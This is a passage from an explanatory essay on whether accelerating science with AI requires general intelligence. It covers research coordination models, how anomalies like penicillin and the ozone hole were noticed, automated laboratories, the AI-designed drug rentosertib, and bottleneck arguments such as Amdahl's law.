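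The ship Hutchins studied supports this objection. The senior members of the team had experience of the other jobs and supervised the whole process, although none could follow everything at once. When a major piece of equipment failed, the team had to improvise a new way to divide the work. The overlaps between fields that Polanyi describes also require scientists who can judge work outside their own.

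Defenders of narrow tools can reply that they never proposed removing people from research. Aguirre's biologists would still run biology, with better tools. People would supply the general ability where specialities meet, as they do now, and the tools would do more of the work within each speciality. The objection is much stronger against a research system made entirely of narrow programs.

Combining knowledge by a routine can also work without general intelligence, once people have designed the routine. Satellite navigation receivers now find a ship's position automatically, without understanding harbours. In the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, Bruno Latour notes Hutchins's claim that computers are a better model of social systems than of individual minds. A computer produces complex results from parts that understand nothing. However, a programmer has to specify the steps, and in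 research the next step often depends on an unexpected result.

The overlap Polanyi describes only requires each scientist to understand a neighbouring field, which is far less than the ability to learn almost any task. It is an open question whether bounded AI systems with overlapping abilities could form a similar chain. For now, people provide most of the overlap, and they could become the bottleneck if tools multiply the number of findings.

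### The costs of coordination

Adding people to a project brings in more knowledge, but it also gives everyone more to keep track of. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a simple model of this, in which a team of n people takes time

$$T(n) = \frac{cE}{n} + bn$$

Here E is the amount of work, c is the human time each unit takes, and b is the coordination each extra person adds. With E = 5,000, c = 1 and b = 0.5, the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the best team shrinks to about 18 people, but the time falls only to about 55.

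That modest gain depends on the model's assumption that b rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the AI gets faster, so that each additional person adds three times as much coordination work. If b stayed at 0.5, the best team would have about 32 people and finish in about 32 units of time. Better coordination would therefore help a lot, whether it came from AI, better software or better management.

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that coordination would limit AI researchers too. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but twice as many researchers may only produce the same paper twice, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the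 results.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools that let them work in parallel. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, they do not hold progress back. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, or settles at a higher but steady rate.

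The AI researchers in Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses might be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model can share their notes and start with the same knowledge. But copies also share biases, so in Kitcher's terms they might all choose method 1. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ability to work in parallel improves.

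AI may also change how many people work under each research leader. The economist Johan Fourie models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgement while other members and AI carry out the work, in *AI and the Research Team* (2026). As AI takes over more tasks, each project needs fewer people, but projects also become cheaper, so the leader starts more of them. If AI does a share s of the tasks, the number of members compared with the number before AI is

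$$\frac{M(s)}{M(0)} = \frac{1-s}{\left[1-(1-r)s\right]^{1/(1-\beta)}}$$

Here r is the cost of AI relative to a person, and β is how strongly output responds to extra work under the same leader. With Fourie's example values, r = 0.1 and β = 0.6, a laboratory with ten members grows to 22 when AI does half the tasks and to 65 when it does 93%. The laboratory then shrinks to 25 members at 99%, and only the leader remains at 100%. At its peak size, it does about 90 times as much work but produces only about 15 times as much output, because one person's judgement has to cover all of the work.

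The model could explain why Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI were 19% smaller, while another study that Fourie cites found larger teams. In this example, teams never shrink in fields where people must keep doing more than about 7% of the tasks, probably including most laboratory science. In Fourie's own data on 2,279 research leaders and about 36,000 papers, AI had no detectable effect on team size through 2025.

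Fourie's central forecast is that teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science will stop growing after 2027 or 2028. If AI ends up doing 80% to 100% of the tasks it could do, there is only about an even chance that team size peaks at all. These forecasts assume the leader's judgement stays fixed, so they do not cover the possibility that AI supplies some of that judgement too.

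## Noticing results nobody was looking for

Research communities can divide up the work they have planned, but some important discoveries came from work that did not go to plan. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another physicist's experiments on electrical discharges when he noticed a glow he could not explain, which led him to discover X-rays. A tool built to measure the discharges would have missed the glow. Cases like this support the argument that an observer needs general intelligence, because nobody can predict which surprise will matter and recognising an important one takes wide knowledge.

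The argument groups together three steps: detecting an unexpected result, ruling out error, and working out what the result means. A system could be good at one of these and useless at another.

### Expectations and surprises

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists can notice an anomaly only if they expected something else. More precise expectations let them notice smaller deviations, but expectations can also hide an anomaly. In an experiment Kuhn cited, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people and included impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. People usually named the impossible cards as ordinary ones, without hesitating. Kuhn also thought scientists are right to set most anomalies aside, because anyone who stopped to examine them all would get little done.

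*Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts lucky discoveries by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and which problem they solved.

| Type | Researchers' aim | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | A particular problem | The same one, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | A particular problem | A different one | Investigators of a wartime explosion found that mustard gas lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
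| Bushian | None in particular | One that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the chemistry of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | None in particular | One that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that broke without scattering, and later used the idea for safety glass |

Goodyear knew what result he wanted, so an automated laboratory that tested every sample for heat resistance could have made his discovery. In the other three cases, somebody had to connect the result to a problem outside the project, and wide knowledge helps more with making such connections. The collection can't show how common each type is, because Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible, and people don't tell stories about surprises that came to nothing.

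### What laboratories do with surprises

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded scientists' weekly meetings instead of relying on their memories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed twelve of these meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 happened again. They then proposed theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84.

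Surprises were therefore common. The scientists dealt with them mainly by running more experiments, but they also discussed them at length. Dunbar's *How scientists think* reports that four meetings of one laboratory included 176 exchanges about 18 unexpected findings and only 23 about 22 expected ones. In another laboratory, a researcher drew eleven conclusions from HIV data, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them.

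Dunbar counted 99 analogies across 16 meetings. All but two came from biology, and the scientists used those two only to explain things to one another. This suggests that interpreting an ordinary surprise takes deep knowledge of one science more than broad knowledge across fields, although rare breakthroughs may be different.

### Penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday and found mould on one of his old culture plates. Colonies of bacteria near the mould had dissolved. Mould was a common accident, and bacteriologists usually threw the spoiled plates away. But Fleming had seen something similar when he discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria. He grew the mould in broth and found that the broth stopped several dangerous kinds of bacteria from growing.

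The contamination was an error, but its effect on the bacteria was real. Software that discarded every contaminated plate would have discarded penicillin too.

Fleming only partly saw what the result meant. His 1929 paper suggested that penicillin might work as an antiseptic, and he was also interested in using it to isolate certain bacteria in the laboratory. He couldn't purify it and largely moved on. About a decade later, Ernst Chain came across the paper while he and Howard Florey were looking into natural substances that kill bacteria. Their Oxford team purified some penicillin, and in May 1940 they infected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive.

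So the last step needed a published record and biochemists who read it, not a single observer who knew everything. A system trained on all the medical literature might have identified the possibility sooner, but someone would still have had to purify an unstable substance.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, traced the popular story that NASA missed the hole in the ozone layer because its software threw away the low readings to a wrong answer a colleague gave on television. He wrote that the colleague had not been directly involved. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had asked NASA about the story and published McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

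NASA's satellite instrument took about 50 million readings a year. Its software kept them all, but flagged any below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as possibly wrong. This was a reasonable rule, since nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, describe what happened next:

1. Processing ran months behind, so the team did not see the readings for October 1983 until mid-1984. The number of flags over Antarctica had jumped, and the team noticed within hours.
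2. They ruled out a fault in the satellite, then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported normal values of about 300 units, but its readings were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths.
3. In October 1984 new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary for a conference that December.
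4. In May 1985, before the conference took place, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their own measurements from Halley Bay. They suggested that chlorine from industrial gases was destroying the ozone.

The Halley Bay data could have settled the matter earlier, but the British team had not sent it to the international archive. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. In *What did NASA know?* (2017), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than trust in algorithms. Farman complained, in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, that NASA would spend millions on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the data. McPeters and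 Bhartia were defending their own team, but the conference summary supports their account.

A single threshold was enough to detect the deviation. Ruling out error took longer and depended on a second measurement, which happened to be wrong. A broadly informed AI with access to both sets of data might have found the ozone hole sooner, but a better archive might also have helped people find it sooner.

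### How a narrow detector works

Modern anomaly detectors are more flexible than NASA's threshold, but many follow a similar principle. They learn from past data how probable each observation x is, and give improbable ones a high score:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Suppose ozone readings follow a bell curve with an average of 300 units and a standard deviation of 30. A reading of 180 is four standard deviations below average, and the chance of one that low or lower is about 1 in 32,000. But among 50 million readings, about 1,600 would be that low by chance. A cluster of them in one place and month would be much more surprising, but a detector can find it only if it uses the place and date of each reading.

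A detector also can't respond to a feature missing from its input. Fahlberg had made saccharin before, by another method, but had no reason to taste it. A detector that recorded only each product's weight and melting point could not have found that saccharin was sweet.

Even a perfect detector has a problem with base rates. Take a million readings that include 10,000 glitches and 10 real effects, and suppose the detector flags all of these and nothing else. The share of flagged readings that are real is

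$$\frac{10}{10{,}000+10} \approx 0.1\%$$

A person who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all. A second test that let through 1% of glitches and 90% of real effects would leave about 100 glitches and 9 real effects, so about 8% of the remaining results would be real. If a third test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the second's, about one glitch and eight real effects would remain. A series of narrow tests can rule out most glitches, as long as the tests don't share weaknesses. But each test may reject something real, as the comparison with the South Pole did.

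### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy about 60 billionths of a second faster than light would have. The difference was far too large to be a statistical fluke. The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got almost the same answer.

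In the laboratories Dunbar studied, scientists usually reconsidered their theory when a surprising result happened again. At OPERA, the repeat experiment used much of the same timing equipment, so it reproduced the error. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal, and a clock that ran at slightly the wrong rate. Other experiments then measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

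Many physicists had doubted the result from the start, partly because of a supernova seen in 1987. Its neutrinos and light reached Earth within hours of each other after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. The supernova's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive. Still, wide knowledge of physics gave people good reason to suspect an error, but finding it took detailed checks of the equipment.

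### Detectors at colliders and in sky surveys

Scientists already use narrow systems to search far more data than they could examine themselves. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and automatic filters discard nearly all the data almost immediately. Most filters look for particular patterns. In 2024 the CMS experiment added AXOL1TL, a neural network that learned what ordinary collisions look like and selects unusual ones, without being given a description of any new particle. Physicists then check whether some kind of event occurs more often than known physics predicts. They can't recover the discarded data, so if a filter relies on the wrong features, evidence of a new particle could be lost permanently.

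Sky surveys leave more room for individual judgement. Software subtracts an old image of a patch of sky from a new one, and a classifier removes artefacts such as satellite trails. Astronomers decide which of the remaining objects deserve time on a larger telescope. They can also teach a detector what interests them. In Michelle Lochner and Bruce Bassett's Astronomaly (2021), an astronomer rates some of the software's suggestions and the software adjusts its ranking. In their tests, this roughly doubled the number of interesting objects in the top hundred.

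People sometimes notice things outside their assigned task. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher who had volunteered to sort galaxies by shape, asked about a strange blob in one of the pictures. Once she had pointed it out, astronomers worked out that it was a cloud of gas lit by a nearby galaxy whose bright centre had since faded. Van Arkel did not need to know what the blob was to notice that it was odd.

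### Do language models notice?

A general-purpose model could in principle draw on the astronomers' knowledge and still flag oddities as van Arkel did. But the playing-card experiment suggests that this knowledge may lead the model to report the expected result instead of the actual one.

In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets and asked three leading models to plot them and describe the result. In one dataset, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. All three models reported the usual relationship, the opposite of what their own plots showed. Trouble reading the plots was not the main cause. Posit, the software company behind the tests, reports that the best model described 92% of plots correctly when the data had neutral labels.

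Newer models do much better. Posit (2026) reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 33% by December and 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But in July, Posit found that models were much less likely to notice the anomaly when a fitted curve was drawn over the data.

Longer projects may be harder. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) led AI agents through simulated versions of 30 neuroscience papers and sometimes gave them false results. When asked about the false results in isolation, many models did no better than guessing. During a project, they sometimes caught a smaller share, which Cui attributes to the effort of keeping a long line of reasoning coherent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in isolation the models judged whether a statement was valid, whereas in a project they had to choose to repeat a study. They seldom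 repeated studies whose results were true. All the models dated from 2025.

A narrow instruction can also make a broad model leave out findings it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung. Four models reported the danger almost every time when asked for all important findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. Most of the models were old, and one flagship model in a wider set of tests resisted the effect. In another 24 cases, a second model with an open-ended instruction found everything the first had left out. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla.

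### Where wide knowledge helps

These results weaken the claim that detecting a surprise requires general intelligence. A narrow detector can detect surprises whenever someone has chosen suitable features, and a general-purpose model can fail despite having all the relevant knowledge. Breadth helps detection most when nobody thought to measure the important feature, such as the taste of saccharin.

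Ruling out error takes routine testing, hands-on work with the equipment, and knowledge of other evidence, as with the exploding star. General-purpose models can already help with records and calculations. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that audit other agents' research by tracing claims to their sources and rerunning analyses. Scientists who worked with the auditors found 14 times as many genuine errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Such an auditor might have suggested checking OPERA's cable, though it could not have tightened it.

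The best argument for breadth is that it helps in recognising what a result means. About 500 people watched the chemist William Ramsay pass electricity through newly discovered gases, but by Yaqub's account only Georges Claude saw that the glow could be sold as lighting. To see this, he needed to know what customers might want as well as how the gas behaved. It is less clear how well AI does this. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can discover the mechanisms behind scientific observations, concludes that the answer is still uncertain. It also relies on AI judges, whose own scientific reasoning limits what they can recognise. In an encouraging example from mathematics, the AI model Claude failed in its first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis but recognised that an unintended result was worth writing up.

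The person or machine that finds an anomaly does not have to interpret it. Florey and Chain used Fleming's observation a decade after he published it, and astronomers explained van Arkel's blob. Narrow detectors combined with human specialists can therefore work, provided that surprises reach the right specialists. If detectors begin to produce thousands of real surprises a year, a general-purpose model could help by matching each one to a specialist, even if it cannot explain them.

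## Experiments, trials and the many small tasks of research

Running an experiment can involve ordering chemicals, calibrating instruments, training a new student and getting approval to use animals. A developer could probably build a tool for any one of these tasks. But there is a long tail of such tasks, each rare but together common enough to matter. Some people therefore think that practical work, more than insight, makes research hard to automate without very broad ability.

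### Counting the tasks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that by the time AI can take over research completely, it will already have automated a wide range of more routine jobs. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, the US occupational survey, lists for medical scientists and judged whether an AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They judged that it could do six, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and handling toxic materials safely, which has the highest importance rating on the list.

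The labels are weak evidence, since Erdil and Barnett describe them as guesses. Weighting the tasks by importance only lowers the share from 43% to 40%, but changing a few labels matters much more. They labelled planning studies and investigating the causes of disease "no", though both involve a great deal of reasoning. Relabelling those two would raise the count to eight out of 14. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. Much of the work fell outside pure reasoning, but these classifications are also guesses, and nobody tested an AI on the tasks. Models have become much better at using computers since then, so the need for physical presence is now the more serious obstacle.

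A year later, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticised the survey's descriptions as far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho instead listed more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, such as watching a training run for problems. They gave each task a rating, which they call subjective, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human help. They split any task whose parts AI would probably automate at very different times, so the length of the list depends partly on how finely they divided the work.

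Even a complete list of research tasks would not show that one system has to do them all. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems doing research might not need to write memos for one another, and people can keep doing the rest. Relying on people would be slower, and the small tasks may take up most of a project. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which reports interviews from 2024, researchers' descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning took up relatively little of a project.

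Erdil and Barnett also have an economic argument for breadth. They estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth. If so, the largest economic gains would come from automating ordinary work rather than from better research tools. They acknowledge that the data may understate how much one firm's research benefits others. Their argument concerns economic growth, so it has little bearing on whether curing a disease takes general AI.

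### Controls, measurements and repairs

Designing an experiment involves several skills, and narrow software is much better at some than at others. One of these skills is choosing controls, the comparisons that rule out other explanations. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a possible treatment for scarred lungs. Some mice received the carrier liquid without the drug, which showed how they did untreated. Others received an existing drug, and if that had seemed useless too, the researchers would have had reason to doubt the experiment. In cells, the team reduced the amount of the drug's target protein without using the drug. This produced similar changes, which makes it less likely that the drug worked in some other way.

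A simple program could check for standard controls. Less obvious controls require someone to imagine how a particular experiment could mislead. The OPERA physicists repeated their neutrino measurement with shorter pulses, but they needed to check a cable in their timing system, which was loose.

Choosing the next measurement is easier to automate. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, and each test takes a day. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any temperature x, the model gives a predicted yield μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near temperatures the chemist has tried and larger elsewhere. One common rule is to test the temperature with the highest score:

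$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The number κ sets how much the program values exploring. The table shows the scores for three temperatures, with invented figures.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if κ = 0 | Score if κ = 2 | Score if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 62 | 2 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| 100 °C | 58 | 6 | 58 | 70 | 82 |
| 140 °C | 40 | 12 | 40 | 64 | 88 |

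With κ at 0, the program picks 80 °C, the temperature it currently predicts will work best. With κ at 2 it picks 100 °C, and at 4 it picks 140 °C, where its predictions are least certain. After each test it updates the model and chooses again. The same method works with several variables at once, when people find it hard to keep track of the possibilities.

In 2020 Aldair Gongora and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to find tough 3D-printed structures, and needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than a search over a regular grid. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost automated laboratory that uses Bayesian optimisation to improve chemical reactions. The method requires no knowledge of anything outside the experiment. But people choose the variables, the range to search and the score, and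 may realise halfway through that they chose badly. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) mentions BOARS, a system that involves a person in the search because fixed targets proved too rigid.

Repairing a failed protocol is the hardest of these jobs to automate with narrow software. If a blocked needle ruins a reaction, the optimiser records a low yield and avoids the temperature it was testing, whereas a technician might check the needle. There are too many possible faults to program a response to each. A general-purpose model can at least suggest causes, because it was trained on a lot of writing about how experiments go wrong. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had revised a standard procedure for cloning DNA and made it 79 times as efficient. Scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried out the experiments and gave the model the results. The procedure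 already worked, so the test involved improving a protocol, which is easier than finding out why one has failed.

### Laboratories that run themselves

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory combined several narrow systems with robots that mix and heat powders. One model, trained on published papers, suggested recipes for materials that calculations predicted would be stable. Another identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. If a recipe worked poorly, a third program proposed a different one. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, 35 of them with the first round of recipes.

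Other chemists, including Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, went through the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. But in real materials, two metals often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds looked like known materials with this kind of disorder. Ceder's team replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

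The robots and recipes therefore worked better than the interpretation. A crystal expert noticed what the software had missed, but that expertise is quite narrow. A program better at recognising disorder might have prevented the mistake, even if it had no ability in biology or law.

Newer laboratories put a general-purpose model in charge. An early system, ChemCrow, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such systems can complete parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a general scientist that works unattended. It cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably good at its laboratory work. The models in that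 study are now old, but the results are a reason not to judge laboratory skill from exam scores.

In the largest trial so far, in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the machinery of cells without the living cells. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, using the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. People chose the protein and the goal, handled the chemicals and helped improve the protocol. Bayesian optimisation already does a similar task, so the result shows that a broad model can run this kind of search, but it doesn't show that a broad model is necessary.

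In other laboratories, manual work may limit research more than intelligence does. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says that industrial robots still struggle with biology, which calls for many small decisions based on faint signals. The article's examples include holding a wriggling mouse pup and feeling that an electrode has gone in wrongly. Even a system with general intelligence would need people for this work if it had no suitable body. Amodei's virtual biologist could direct them, but the work would go only as fast as people could do it by hand.

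### Rentosertib, from target to patients

The drug that Ren and colleagues tested in mice is now called rentosertib. Insilico Medicine is developing it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and, without treatment, typically kills within two to three years. The drug's history shows which parts of drug development are now done with bounded tools.

1. People chose the disease, collected data from patients' tissue and limited the search to a few classes of protein. A program called PandaOmics combined those data with scientific papers and maps of how proteins interact, and ranked a protein called TNIK first.
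2. People chose which pocket on TNIK the drug should fit and one of the bonds it should form. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that met these conditions.
3. Researchers made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but liver samples broke them down quickly and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing fixed this.
4. Researchers tested the drug in cells, mice and rats, and then in healthy volunteers, including 78 in the main phase 1 trial.
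5. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks.

PandaOmics includes language models, but each program does only its own part of drug discovery. The programs also relied on earlier work by biologists, who had linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring and had published its structure.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the 12-week phase 2a trial, which measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, this rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below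 zero to about 250. The trial also tested two other dosing schedules, and picking the best of three makes a lucky result more likely. The drug looks promising, but it still might not work.

Ren and colleagues took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing. Insilico says it now averages 13 months for this stage, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That saves roughly one and a half to three years of a process that can take more than a decade. Even an AI that did this stage instantly would save only another 13 months.

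The later stages have been much slower. The phase 2a trial began enrolling patients in June 2023, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the trial's design "surprisingly traditional", with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the company, told reporters that once there is a candidate drug, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

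A more capable AI could help most by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Ren and colleagues note that researchers often discover a target is wrong only in phase 2, years after choosing it. Avoiding such failures would be far more valuable than starting faster, but it would require a better understanding of human disease. It is unclear whether better analysis of existing data could provide that understanding or whether new measurements are needed.

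### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (March 2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that data, regulation and incentives limit progress on cancer more than intelligence does. AI does well where there are complete rules, as in chess, or plenty of good data, as with protein structures. Biology has no complete rules, and researchers have not measured human bodies in enough detail to make up for that, so progress mostly has to wait for measurements. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, as do Tegmark and Aguirre.

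Javorsky's own summary of the essay describes the obstacles. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI trained on those findings would learn the errors too. Trials take as long as the disease does. Regulators judge a drug by its average effect, so one that works very well in 30% of patients may never reach them. Some useful drugs aren't profitable. AI helped discover the antibiotic halicin, which researchers validated in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky attributes this to the poor economics of antibiotics. Rentosertib may face a milder version of this problem. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports the view that the two existing drugs for the disease, though far from ideal, will be hard to displace once their patents expire and they become cheaper.

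Javorsky's historical argument is less convincing. Javorsky argues that cancer deaths and drug approvals stayed largely flat even as the time medical knowledge takes to double fell, by some estimates, from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. But the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, and the number of new drugs approved each year has roughly doubled since the 2000s. More papers also do not amount to more intelligence. The burden of knowledge would produce many more papers with few extra cures, and a machine that could read them all might help.

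In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the essay. Marcus agrees with most of it, including the point about incentives, but thinks Javorsky underestimates both the importance of better algorithms and how far away they are. Marcus argues that beating cancer will take institutional reform as well as AI that can reason much more deeply about chemistry, physics and biology. In the near term, Marcus expects AI to help mainly by giving people better tools.

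Amodei accepts many of the same obstacles, so the remaining disagreement is about how far AI can reduce them. Transformer quotes a more recent essay in which Amodei predicts many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and asks regulators not to be too sceptical of them. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that proving a drug works takes just as long even when the drug is more likely to succeed. A trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to follow them for five years. Teslo would prefer more and faster early trials in people. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that researchers also learn about a disease from trials, so trials would remain useful even if every drug were almost certain to work.

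These obstacles are reasons to doubt that general AI would be a quick remedy, but narrow tools face them too. A program that finds targets faster doesn't make antibiotics profitable or shorten a year-long trial. Javorsky wants more funding for specialised AI, but most of the ten "blockers" in her plan concern measurement, funding and regulation. If she is right, neither kind of AI will bring a tenfold acceleration without reforms in those areas, and the choice between them matters less than either side suggests.

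One item in the plan, finding reliable surrogate biomarkers, does require great scientific ability. These are early measurements that predict how patients will eventually do, and Javorsky calls finding them the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". Such biomarkers could shorten trials from a decade to a few years, and a broad AI might be good at finding them. The rentosertib trial produced a possible example in COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring. Its blood levels fell during treatment, and they tended to fall most in the patients whose breathing improved most. But researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see their long-term results before they could trust COL1A1 as a substitute for those results.

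## What happens to progress when AI does only some of the tasks

Insilico's programs sped up the early stage of drug discovery far more than the whole process, because clinical trials still took years. Economists call slow but necessary tasks like these trials weak links or bottlenecks. Their models of how much such tasks slow overall progress give a rough estimate of the share of research AI would have to take over to make progress ten times faster.

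### Why one slow task matters so much

The simplest model comes from computing. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction p of the original running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent on analysis and writing and four on experiments. An AI that made the analysis and writing ten times faster would cut the project to 4.6 months, or about 2.2 times as fast. An AI that did them instantly would cut it to four months, or 2.5 times as fast. Most of the possible gain comes from the tenfold speedup, and an AI that was even faster at analysis and writing would save at most another 0.6 months.

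Amdahl's law is a kind of harmonic mean, which averages the times that tasks take instead of their speeds. Suppose two equally large tasks both start at a speed of 1. If one speeds up to 100, the ordinary average of the two speeds is 50.5, but the harmonic mean is only 1.98, and it stays below 2 however fast that task becomes.

The economist Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to quality in his O-ring theory (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of work on each task. If a project has 20 tasks and each has a 99% chance of going right, the project succeeds about 82% of the time. If one task's chance drops to 50%, the project succeeds about 41% of the time, and making the other 19 tasks perfect raises that only to 50%.

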